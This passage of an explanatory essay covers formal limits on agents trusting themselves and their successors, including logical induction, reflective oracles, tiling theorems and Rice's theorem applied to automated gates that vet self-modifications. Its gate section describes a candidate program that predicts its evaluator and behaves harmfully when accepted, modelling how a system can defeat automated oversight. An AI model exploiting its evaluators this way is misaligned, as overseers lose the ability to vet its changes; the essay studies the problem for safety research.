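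Such a logic may better describe an agent that holds opinions about its own opinions, but it doesn't remove the obstacle for an agent that acts on formal proofs. The three facts are theorems about provability in Peano arithmetic or ZFC, so they hold however one describes belief.

### How much depends on the obstacle

The post that introduced Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft concedes that its contents are far from how a realistic AI would work, and they do not claim that the Löbian obstacle will prevent anyone from building AI. The post defends the work by analogy with chess. A method for playing perfect chess with unlimited computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, but someone who couldn't describe that method would be too confused about chess to build a real chess computer. Similarly, someone who cannot say how an idealised agent should approve its successor is probably not ready to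 build a real agent that reliably keeps its goals while changing itself.

One reader of the post objected that proof-based agents are only one of a huge number of possible models of a self-improving system, along with the Chinese economy and a chess program that adjusts its own scoring of positions. The reader saw no reason to expect work on one model chosen so early to apply to the machines people eventually build. A commenter replied that a precise model is useful even if it is wrong, because researchers can say exactly where it fails.

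The objection is a good reason not to treat the obstacle as a forecast, and the comparison with chess doesn't fully answer it. The rules of chess were known before anyone built a chess computer, but nobody knew in 2013 what kind of system would first be able to rewrite itself. The reply is more convincing, because the work did lead to precise results. Before the draft, it was not obvious that an agent could trust an endless line of successors never to do something, but could not trust them in the same way to do something eventually.

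Some of the work has also been implemented in software. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, a later paper discussed in review notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, draws on one of Fallenstein's ideas for getting around the obstacle and applies it in a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks formal proofs. Even there, the reasoning is about mathematical statements, not an uncertain world.

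According to the post, the main gap in the draft is uncertainty. A proof remains valid whatever else an agent learns, so a parent can rely on its successor's proofs without knowing what new information the successor will have. But a probability can change with every new observation, so an action that looks safe to the successor may look dangerous to the parent, or the other way round. The draft has no general rule for when the parent should accept the successor's judgement.

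## Does reasoning with probabilities instead of proofs remove the limits?

Reasoning with probabilities removes some of the contradictions that yes-or-no beliefs produce, but the underlying limits remain. An agent can have a consistent degree of belief in a sentence about that same degree of belief, and it can trust its own later beliefs in a way that Löb's theorem rules out for proofs. But it can know its own probabilities only approximately, and the known guarantees either hold only as thinking time goes to infinity or require a device that no program can simulate.

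### A sentence about its own probability

Suppose an agent always knows its own probabilities exactly. Let S be the sentence "my probability for S is below 1/2", which the diagonal lemma can construct, and let x be the agent's probability for S.

- If x is below 1/2, the agent knows this and is certain that S is true. Then x is 1, which is not below 1/2.
- If x is 1/2 or more, the agent knows this and is certain that S is false. Then x is 0, which is below 1/2.

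So no value of x is possible. Now suppose that the agent can know its probabilities to within any margin, however small, but never exactly. If x were 0.4, the agent would know that x is between 0.39 and 0.41, so it would be certain that S is true, which contradicts x being 0.4. The same happens at 0.4999 with a smaller margin, and every value above 1/2 fails in a similar way. But if x is exactly 1/2, the agent knows only that x is within some range around 1/2, such as 0.499 to 0.501. It can't tell whether x is below 1/2, however small the margin is, so it can give S a probability of 1/2 without contradicting itself.

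This consistency leaves the agent permanently unable to learn that S is false. Anyone who knows the agent's exact probability can see that S is false, because 1/2 is not below 1/2.

### A theory that describes its own probabilities

Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language. Such a definition would be a formula True for which the theory proves "True('φ') if and only if φ", for every sentence φ. The diagonal lemma would then produce a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", so the theory would contradict itself.

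In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability. MIRI announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), which called it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

They start with a consistent theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, and add a symbol P that stands for the probability of a sentence. T has no axioms about P. An assignment ℙ of probabilities to sentences is coherent if it gives 1 to everything T proves and 0 to every contradiction, and if ℙ(φ) is always the sum of ℙ(φ and ψ) and ℙ(φ and not ψ). The question is whether some coherent assignment also meets a reflection condition, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

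if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Here ℙ is the agent's actual probability, and P is the symbol the agent uses to refer to it. For any two bounds that its probability lies between, the condition makes the agent certain that it lies between them, but not certain of the exact value. The condition also applies to sentences that mention P, including S, whose probability it forces to be 1/2.

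The proof that such an assignment exists uses a fixed point:

1. Take the set of all coherent assignments. The average of two coherent assignments is coherent, so the set is convex. It is also compact, a technical condition which ensures, roughly, that limits of coherent assignments are coherent too.
2. For each coherent ℙ, let F(ℙ) be the set of coherent assignments that are certain of all the bounds on ℙ. They give probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b" whenever a < ℙ(φ) < b.
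3. F(ℙ) is never empty. Since T has no axioms about P, one can take a model of T, let P mean ℙ, and give probability 1 to everything that is then true.
4. F(ℙ) is convex, and it has no sudden jumps of the kind that would prevent a fixed point. This step needs the strict inequalities in the condition.
5. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to functions whose values are sets, now provides an assignment ℙ that belongs to F(ℙ). This ℙ meets the reflection condition.

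The result has serious weaknesses as a design for an agent. No program can compute ℙ. If one could, it could also go through all sentences in order and add either the sentence or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of everything added so far above 0. This would produce a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic that a program can list, which Gödel's first theorem rules out. A coherent agent must also be certain of every theorem, including those with proofs too long for anyone to write out.

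A limit on self-trust also remains, as with Gödel's second theorem. An agent that is coherent and meets the reflection condition cannot be certain that it does both. Suppose S is true, so that P(S) is below 1/2. The reflection condition, with a = −1 and b = 1/2, then requires the agent to be certain of S, so P(S) would be 1, which is a contradiction. If the agent were certain that it is coherent and meets the condition, it would therefore be certain that S is false, and P(S) would be 0 instead of 1/2. The agent must therefore give a probability of at least 1/2 to the claim that it is incoherent or fails the condition, although this claim is false.

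### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm, which a computer could run, for handling uncertainty about the results of reasoning. For example, you may know how to compute the 87,653rd digit of π and still not know whether it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, that follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the theory requires you to be as sure of it as you are that 1 + 1 = 2.

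Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds to a public list of theorems, and the reasoner sets prices for sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 1/2. Traders are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell. They must be efficient, meaning their computing time on day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n³.

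A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose that, for each program in a long series, the market price is 80 cents both for "this program outputs 0" and for "this program outputs 1". A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.60 and will owe at most $1, because the program cannot output both, so the trader gains at least 60 cents per program. Under this criterion, a logical inductor must eventually stop setting such prices, even for programs that nobody has had time to run.

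The algorithm that sets the prices has three components:

- The *market maker* takes one trader and finds prices at which the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. Over all days, this adds up to at most $1.
- The *budgeter* alters a trader so that its losses stay within a set budget.
- The *trading firm* combines all efficient traders, with budgets, into a single trader. If any efficient trader can exploit a market, the firm can too.

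The algorithm runs the market maker against the trading firm. The firm can never gain more than $1, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does either.

The market maker can do this because it can work out how the trader would respond to any prices before it sets them. It raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever the trader would sell. Suppose a trader buys 0.8 − p shares at a price of p dollars, selling if that number is negative. At 30 cents the trader would buy half a share, so the market maker raises the price to 80 cents, where the trader would buy none. If a trader buys at every price, the market maker raises the price to $1, where the trader has nothing to gain. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the sentences together, provided that the traders' purchases and sales change continuously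 with the prices. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents might leave the market maker with no suitable price, just as a budget program that switches abruptly at a forecast of 1/2 leaves no correct forecast.

### What a logical inductor learns about itself

Prices are the output of a program, so the market can also trade in sentences about its own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it learns to price these sentences correctly. Their introspection theorem is about a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can write down efficiently, with one for each day. Take the bounds 0.6 and 0.8, and let δₙ be any efficiently computable margins that shrink towards 0. The theorem then guarantees errors εₙ, also shrinking towards 0, such that:

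- if the price of φₙ on day n is inside the bounds by more than δₙ, the price of "φₙ costs between 60 and 80 cents on day n" is above 1 − εₙ;
- if the price of φₙ is outside the bounds by more than δₙ, the price of that sentence is below εₙ.

The theorem guarantees nothing when the price is within δₙ of a bound, and the prices of paradoxical sentences end up that close. An example is the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents", with one such sentence for each day n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. If the price were clearly lower, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it, and if the price were clearly higher, the sentence would be false and they would sell it.

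They compare this to a situation in which a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." The more confident you become that the claim is true, the more reason you have to think it false, and vice versa. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you cannot tell which side of it the scanner will show.

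The price is just below 80 cents on some days and just above on others, so some of the sentences are true. The fraction that are true keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%, although the theorem does not guarantee that it converges. Someone with enough computing power can tell whether a day's sentence is true by calculating that day's price to many decimal places.

The contrary agent's own predictor therefore still cannot predict it. Suppose the budget program pays the printer on exactly the days when the market price of "it will pay today" is below 50 cents. The price approaches 50 cents, the least informative forecast possible.

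Two more theorems are about later beliefs. The first is that the price of a sentence today approaches the price that the market expects it to have on a given later day. A logical inductor does not, after enough time, think a sentence unlikely while expecting to think it likely next month. The second theorem is, roughly,

probability now of φ, given that my later probability for φ exceeds p, is at least p.

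Suppose the budget program has a month to analyse a payment plan. Today it gives the plan less than a 50% probability of being safe. But if it supposes that in a month it will give a probability above 95%, then under that supposition it gives the plan at least a 95% probability of being safe. This is a probabilistic counterpart of the step from "φ is provable" to φ, which Löb's theorem blocks. The program does not have to know how its later self will reach its conclusion, so this is a form of Vingean reflection.

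The theorem avoids paradox by replacing the sharp condition "exceeds p" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 just above p. The sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below 1/2" shows why the gradual weight is needed. Given that the later probability is exactly 1/2, the sentence is false, so a logical inductor gives it a probability near 0. Given only that the later probability is extremely close to 1/2, the inductor gives the sentence a probability of about 1/2.

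### How much the theorems promise

Gödel's and Turing's limits still apply to logical inductors. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor comes to give a probability near 1 by day n to the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols". But its probability for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because neither the sentence nor its negation contradicts the axioms. Similarly, if a program runs forever but the theory cannot prove it, the inductor's probability on day n that the program halts within f(n) steps approaches 0, but its probability that the program never halts does not approach 1.

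Timing is a bigger problem for an agent that has to act. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that certain quantities become approximately equal, meaning that the difference between them tends to 0 as the days go on. The prices could still be badly wrong for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days. The theorems are also about patterns in endless sequences of sentences. Whether the market is right about a particular sentence on a given day depends on whether it has learned the pattern by then.

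So the trustees cannot use the self-trust theorem to decide whether to believe the budget program on Friday. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge "poor convergence bounds" and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing time inefficiently and has no method for choosing which questions to work on.

The theorems also cover only the later beliefs of the same algorithm. They would apply if the budget program kept running its current market for another month, but not if it switched to a market with a new design.

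### Oracles that answer at random

A different approach starts with the contrary agent and asks what a predictor would have to do to avoid being wrong about it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) answers this with an imaginary device that programs can consult. The programs can also flip coins, and each one of interest eventually outputs 0 or 1. A program gives the oracle a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p. M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle is reflective if it follows these rules:

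- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability below p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Let M be the program that asks the oracle about M with p = 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability q, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, making 1 − q equal to 0. If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0, making 1 − q equal to 1. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, so the oracle must answer this question at random, because either fixed answer would produce a contradiction.

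Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can follow the rules for all such programs at once. A halting oracle would not be enough, because it can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that consult it.

This lets agents model other agents that are as powerful as they are. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. If each player is a program that predicts the other by running its code, neither program ever finishes.

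With a reflective oracle, each player instead writes a small comparison program and asks whether it outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2. If u(1) and u(0) are the player's expected gains from its two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1, the comparison program outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

An agent's comparison program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. Let action 1 be heads, and suppose the second player chooses heads with probability q. The first player then gains q on average from heads and 1 − q from tails, so its program outputs 1 with probability q. If the first player chooses heads with probability r, the second player's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. The oracle's answers are consistent only if q and r are both 1/2.

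This is the Nash equilibrium of the game, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle.

Accurate mutual prediction does not make these agents cooperate. In the charities' joint appeal, each charity is $250 better off not paying, whatever the other does. With the gains rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each comparison program outputs "pay" with probability 0.375, so neither charity pays, whereas two FairBots would both have paid.

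A reflective oracle is not a program, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses at its behaviour that eventually approach the right answer. The halting problem is also limit-computable. One can guess that a program runs forever and change the guess if it halts, but while it is still running, nobody knows whether the guess is final.

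*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct limit-computable strategies for any computable game. Some of these strategies eventually come within any chosen margin of a Nash equilibrium, even if the players don't know at first what game they are playing. As with logical induction, the players get no signal that they have come close enough.

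### Putting AIXI inside its world

AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning agent, treats its own actions as coming from outside its environment. The most direct way to embed it in its environment is to have it treat its actions and observations as one sequence produced by a single unknown process. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter, who call this version joint AIXI, prove part of that assumption.

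They test joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where the reward always equals the agent's last action, either 0 or 1. They show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the whole series of rewards falls towards 0. Ordinary AIXI's probability for the same rewards stays above a fixed positive number, because this environment is one of its hypotheses from the start. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis also gains weight by predicting the agent's own actions, even if it is wrong about the rewards.

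The failure depends on how joint AIXI assigns probabilities to the possible next symbols. These probabilities can add up to less than 1 because the process that produces the sequence might stop. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the agent learn to predict every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether this also holds for environments that involve chance, but they think it unlikely.

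The proof of failure also assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce the harmful sequence, so the theorem does not show that joint AIXI would behave badly if someone could run it.

Reflective oracles avoid the problem. Suppose AIXI has access to such an oracle and its hypotheses include all environments that use the same oracle. The agent is then no more powerful than the environments it reasons about, and its own behaviour is among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this version of AIXI excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Its main limitation, in their view, is that it still has unlimited computing power. An agent that can already compute everything it needs has no obvious use for a better program, so it is unclear how this one would treat a chance to improve itself.

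*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops the same idea for groups of agents. Each agent assigns probabilities to whole universes that include itself, and predicts its own actions as well as its observations. If the agent gives the true universe a positive probability from the start, a condition called a grain of truth, its predictions approach the true probabilities. This holds even if the other agents keep learning and changing.

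Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents come to play approximately a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent acts as well as it can given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar it is to the others. They use reflective oracles to build a version that has a grain of truth in every computable universe.

Because these agents predict themselves and others together, they treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose both charities in the joint appeal run the same program of this kind. Each program reasons that if it pays, its copy probably pays too, and the charity gains $500. If it does not pay, its copy probably does not either, and the charity gains nothing. So both pay, unlike the agents of Fallenstein and colleagues, which treat the other's choice as fixed. Decision theorists disagree about which way of reasoning is rational,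 and the convergence theorem does not show which is.

The result depends heavily on the grain of truth condition, which requires an agent's hypotheses to cover its own behaviour. This condition is hard to meet for most rich sets of hypotheses, and the universal version meets it only by using an oracle.

### Tiling with probabilities

None of this yet answers when an agent should let a successor's judgement replace its own, a question left open by the work on the Löbian obstacle. Abram Demski took it up in *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to work with him on tiling. He argues that reflective oracles do not help much, because they give a program a kind of "prophecy" about every computation, including itself. An agent that could foresee everything its successor will do would not need Vingean reflection. He thinks logical induction is a more realistic starting point, and mentions a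 limited tiling result for it.

When a reader asked about the Löbian obstacle, someone who is evidently Demski replied that he had lost interest in that approach. He wrote that probabilistic results seem strong enough and need "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He would also rather prove that a whole system has certain safety properties, and that these properties tile, than require a separate proof of safety for every action. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

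*Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, contains a theorem about an agent that follows a form of updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses its response to each possible observation based on what its original beliefs imply about the results of that response. Under the theorem's assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself to its best ordinary action. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later working note by others that builds on the paper, restates the theorem and its assumptions.

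The theorem assumes that the agent's original beliefs are coherent and that it knows all logical consequences of what it knows. A modification can do only one thing, which is to fix in advance how the agent will respond to one later observation. For example, the budget program might write into its code today that if the boiler breaks, it will buy a new one at once. The proof that it has no reason to do this uses four further assumptions:

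1. *Fine-Grained Fairness.* Writing the rule into the code is worth exactly as much as some ordinary action today followed by buying the boiler when the time comes. This is at most the value of the best combined plan for today and for the day the boiler breaks.
2. *Faith in Joint Argmax.* The agent expects to do as well if it leaves the later choice to "whichever action belongs to the best combined plan" as it would by fixing that action now.
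3. *Action Coordination.* The later action in the best combined plan is also the one that the agent would pick by looking for the best later action on its own.
4. *Knowledge of the Decision Procedure.* The agent already takes it for granted that it will choose in this way, so supposing that it will do so does not change what it expects.

Together, these show that writing the rule into the code is worth no more than taking the best ordinary action today and leaving the later choice open.

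The theorem requires trust mainly through its second assumption, Faith in Joint Argmax, which rules out any doubt that the later self will choose correctly. Suppose the best combined plan is worth 100, but the budget program assigns a 10% chance to its later self missing the right choice, which would lose 50. Leaving the choice open is then worth only 95, so the program would write the rule into its code instead. The fourth assumption also requires some trust that the later self will still be running the same procedure. The theorem therefore describes what follows when an agent trusts its own future choices, but doesn't give it an independent reason to trust them.

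The working note tries to replace this faith with learning. It first shows that an error in the second assumption does not grow during the proof. If the agent expects to lose at most 5 by leaving the choice open, its preference for modifying itself is also at most 5. The note then considers an agent that makes the choice many times and learns from the results. If the agent tries every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely, its average preference for modifying itself tends to 0 under some further assumptions.

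An average is weak protection against a mistake the agent cannot undo. If the budget program strongly prefers a harmful modification on day 1,000 and never again, its average preference over a million days is close to 0, but that one rewrite may be enough to ruin the charity. According to the note, the agent does not have to carry out a modification to learn its value, because by Fine-Grained Fairness some series of ordinary actions has the same value. But the agent still has to try every combination of ordinary actions, including sending the whole balance to a stranger if that is on its list of actions.

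Real modifications also have side effects. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026), Demski notes that the original theorem treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are known and certain. His follow-up, *Communication & Trust*, assumes instead that every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This assumption better fits a program whose ordinary file operations might damage its own code.

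Trust between different reasoners is still an open problem. Abram Demski's profile on the website of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes a project on when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents progress by AI. The self-trust theorem does not answer this question because it is about one inductor's confidence in its own later prices.

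## Can an automatic test accept exactly the good self-modifications?

The charity's trustees need to know which rewrites of the budget program to allow, whatever the program concludes about itself. Ideally, they would have an automatic test for this. A gate is an automatic test that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed change to an agent. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from current practice, including test suites, automated reviewers and reward models, which are programs trained to score another program's output.

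An automatic test can mistakenly accept a change that is not an improvement, or reject one that is. A sound test never makes the first mistake, and a complete test never makes the second. Each requirement is easy to meet alone, because a test that rejects everything is sound and a test that accepts everything is complete. But no test can meet both for all programs, mainly because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

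### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about behavioural properties, which depend on what a program does rather than on its text. If, on every input, two programs either give the same output or both give none, then both have the property or neither does.

"Never overdraws the account" is a behavioural property, because if two versions of the budget program make the same payments, either both overdraw the account or neither does. "Pays more invoices on time than the current version" is also a behavioural property. "Contains a line that compares each payment with the balance" is not, because a programmer can write the same check in a different way.

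Speed is not a behavioural property in this sense either, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, which one can check by running it for seven steps.

A behavioural property is trivial if every program has it or no program does. Rice's theorem states that for any non-trivial behavioural property, no program that always halts can correctly determine which programs have the property.

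One proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a gate could correctly determine whether any given program ever overdraws the account. For any program M, we can write a budget program that runs M and then sends the whole balance to the printer twice. This program overdraws the account if M halts, and never makes a payment if M runs forever. We could therefore use the gate to determine whether any program M halts. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

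*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) gives a shorter proof using Kleene's recursion theorem. Suppose a gate decides some property that program a has and program b lacks. We can then write a program that obtains its own text, runs the gate on it, and behaves like b if the gate classifies it as having the property, and like a otherwise. The gate is wrong about this program in both cases, just as a predictor is wrong about its contrary agent.

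### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

Moser and colleagues use the same construction for a gate that compares an old version p with a new version q. They give a program a score of 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and a score of 0 otherwise. A change is an improvement if q scores higher than p.

Their Theorem 1 states that no gate is both sound and complete for this score. Suppose that V is such a gate, and let p be a program that outputs 0 on input 0, so that its score is 0. The candidate q does the following on input 0:

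1. It obtains its own text.
2. It runs V on p and on that text, to find out whether V accepts the change from p to q.
3. If V accepts, q outputs 0. If V rejects, q outputs 1.

Because V always halts, q always outputs something. If V accepts q, q scores 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, q scores 1 and is better than p, so V is not complete.

Moser and colleagues show that the proof works for any score that depends only on behaviour, as long as some possible behaviour scores higher than another. For example, the trustees might count how many invoices the program pays on time. Suppose the current version pays half of them on time and some better program would pay them all. A candidate can run the gate on itself, behave like the current version if the gate accepts it, and behave like the better program if the gate rejects it. If accepted, it could instead send the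 balance to a stranger, because that is not an improvement either.

When a sound gate wrongly rejects q, the charity loses only one improvement, but when a complete gate wrongly accepts q, the charity may lose its money. The theorem allows a gate that never accepts a harmful change, but such a gate will also reject some good ones.

One way to build a sound gate is to require a proof with every candidate and check it. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many improvements under their score. Proving that q improves on p requires proving that p scores 0, and if p scores 0 because it runs forever on input 0, there may be no proof of that. This problem doesn't arise if p outputs 0, because any improvement on p then halts and outputs 1, and the record of that run proves it. How much a proof-checking gate misses therefore depends on how well one understands the old version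 as well as the new one.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a gate that judges single candidates, Theorem 1 is "close to a restatement of Rice's theorem". Once p is fixed, "is better than p" is a non-trivial behavioural property of q, so no gate can decide it. They argue that their proof goes further by constructing a specific candidate that defeats the gate, whereas Rice's theorem states only that no correct gate exists. This adds little, since the short proof of Rice's theorem also constructs such a program.

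The paper's main contribution is to define the problem precisely for systems that propose changes to themselves. Moser and colleagues claim no new mathematical techniques, and they provide a version of the proofs that the proof assistant Lean can check. Their candidate is also a simple model of how a system that can predict its evaluator's decisions can exploit them, a problem developers already face.

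### Searching for a single improvement

A designer might ask only for a way to find one version better than the current one, rather than a correct decision about every candidate. If the budget program drafts a long list of new versions, the search could skip any that are hard to judge.

Moser and colleagues consider a searcher that receives the old version p and the code of a generator, a program that produces an endless list of proposals. The searcher always halts and returns either one of the proposals or "none". It is sound if every proposal it returns is an improvement. It is weakly complete if it never returns "none" when the list contains an improvement.

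Their Theorem 2 states that no searcher is both sound and weakly complete for all generators. For any searcher S, they construct a generator whose first proposal is a special program q and whose other proposals are all copies of p. As before, p has a score of 0. The program q runs S on this generator. It outputs 0 if S returns q, and 1 if S returns anything else. There are three possibilities:

- If S returns q, then q has a score of 0 and is not an improvement, so S is not sound.
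- If S returns a copy of p, that is not an improvement either, so again S is not sound.
- If S returns "none", then q has a score of 1, and S has missed an improvement that was on the list.

Moser and colleagues describe this as a stronger result than Rice's theorem, because the searcher's task looks easier than the gate's. But Theorem 2 follows directly from Theorem 1. For any candidate q, one can write a generator that repeatedly proposes q. Given this generator, a sound and weakly complete searcher would return q if q is an improvement and "none" otherwise, so it would work as a sound and complete gate, which Theorem 1 rules out.

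This shorter proof also shows why the result is not as discouraging as it may seem. The theorem covers only searches that must succeed even when there is just one proposal, and searching is easier than judging when there are many different ones. If the budget program drafts a thousand versions and a hundred are clearly better, a search may well find one of those.

### Gates that use chance, secrecy, memory or people

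Real gates are often more complicated than V, and some make random choices. Suppose a gate tosses ten coins, accepts every improvement with a probability of at least 2/3, and accepts anything else with a probability of at most 1/3. An ordinary program can run the gate once for each of the 1,024 possible results of the tosses and count how often it accepts. The count is at least 683 if the candidate is an improvement and at most 341 if it is not. A program that accepts exactly when the count is above 512 would therefore be a sound and complete gate with no randomness. Theorem 1 rules out such a program, so the random gate cannot exist either.

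The same argument works if the number of tosses varies, as long as the gate halts whatever the coins show. Moser and colleagues add that a 1956 result by Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro extends it to gates that halt with probability 1.

Keeping the gate's code secret would not make the gate both sound and complete. An outsider who can't read the code can't write the candidate q that runs it, but q still exists. Secrecy also tends to weaken over time, because a system that sees which of its proposals the gate accepts can learn to predict the gate.

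Moser and colleagues note that their construction fails if the proposals do not depend on the gate. Even then, the guarantee is not restored for all programs. A program written without any knowledge of the gate can list all candidates of the form "run M, then output 1", with one for each program M. If p outputs 0, each candidate is an improvement exactly when its M halts, so a gate that judged the whole list correctly would solve the halting problem. Every gate therefore makes infinitely many mistakes on the list, because a finite number could be corrected with a table of exceptions.

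Secrecy and independence can still help in practice, because they make it less likely that anyone will propose a candidate designed to defeat the gate. The theorems do not measure how often a gate fails, and a gate that fails only on programs nobody proposes may be good enough for the charity.

A gate with a memory could change its standards after each decision, but in any given state it is an ordinary gate and fails on some candidate. Dividing the work among several programs does not help either. Moser and colleagues point out that one can combine a proposer, a reviewer and a coordinator into a single program that does the same things, and the proof then applies to it.

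The theorems do not cover a gate that relies on a person's judgment, because a person is not a program that always halts. Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on evidence from outside the automatic loop. But the theorems do not show that people would judge correctly. If some program would match the trustees' answers on every candidate, then Theorem 1 applies to that program, and the trustees make the same mistakes. Even if no such program exists, the trustees could overlook an error in 100,000 lines of code.

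### All programs and one program

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but not a proof about a particular program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) warns against confusing the two when applying the theorem to questions such as whether a machine is moral.

Only an infinite set of questions can be undecidable. Suppose the trustees ask whether version 12 of the budget program ever overdraws the account. The correct answer is yes or no, so one of two short programs, "print yes" or "print no", gives it. The difficulty is finding out which answer is correct, and sometimes that is easy.

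The same confusion comes up in discussions of agents that read each other's code. In the forum thread *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, someone asks how one agent could work out another's properties from its source code, given Rice's theorem. One reply points out that the program "return 0" provably halts, even though no method decides halting for all programs. Another mentions programming languages such as Coq, whose rules exclude programs that run forever. PrudentBot's reasoning about FairBot is another example, because each proof is about one particular program.

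In their work on tiling, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff point out that a designer doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs, because it can keep to programs it understands. The trustees can do this by allowing only new versions whose overdraft check is easy to find. That gate is sound for the overdraft guarantee. It rejects some safe programs, but a programmer can usually get one accepted by rewriting it more readably.

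In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue from Rice's theorem that no method can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a given standard. But they also argue that one can list infinitely many AIs that provably meet the standard, by building them from a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. For the budget program, such operations might include changing how it ranks invoices and adjusting its donation forecast. Any series of these changes leaves the overdraft check in place, so one proof covers all the resulting versions.

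Some individual programs are safe but cannot be proved safe in a given theory. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in ZFC and overdraws the account if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the program is safe, but ZFC cannot prove this. A stronger theory may prove it. A designer who wants a reliable budget program has no reason to write one like this.

### Programs that always halt

A language that allows only programs that halt makes some behavioural questions decidable. The standard example is a language for the primitive recursive functions in which the number of rounds of each loop is fixed before the loop starts. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) notes that Rice's theorem is false for these functions. For example, "outputs 1 on input 0" is a non-trivial behavioural property, and running the program on input 0 decides it. Moser and colleagues'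 Theorem 1 uses this property as its score, so a gate can be both sound and complete for that score if all the candidates are programs of this kind.

However, the trustees want a guarantee about every day, which means infinitely many inputs. For any program M, we can write a budget program that on day n runs M for n steps and overdraws the account if M has halted. Each day's run takes finitely many steps, so the budget program always halts. It keeps the account from ever being overdrawn if and only if M never halts, and no method can determine for every M whether it halts.

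*Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* shows that several other questions about all inputs are undecidable, such as whether a function ever gives the same output for two different inputs. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) describes exactly which properties of these functions are decidable. According to *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026), fixed limits on both the number of steps and the number of states make all behavioural properties decidable.

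### Will a safe program still be safe after its next change?

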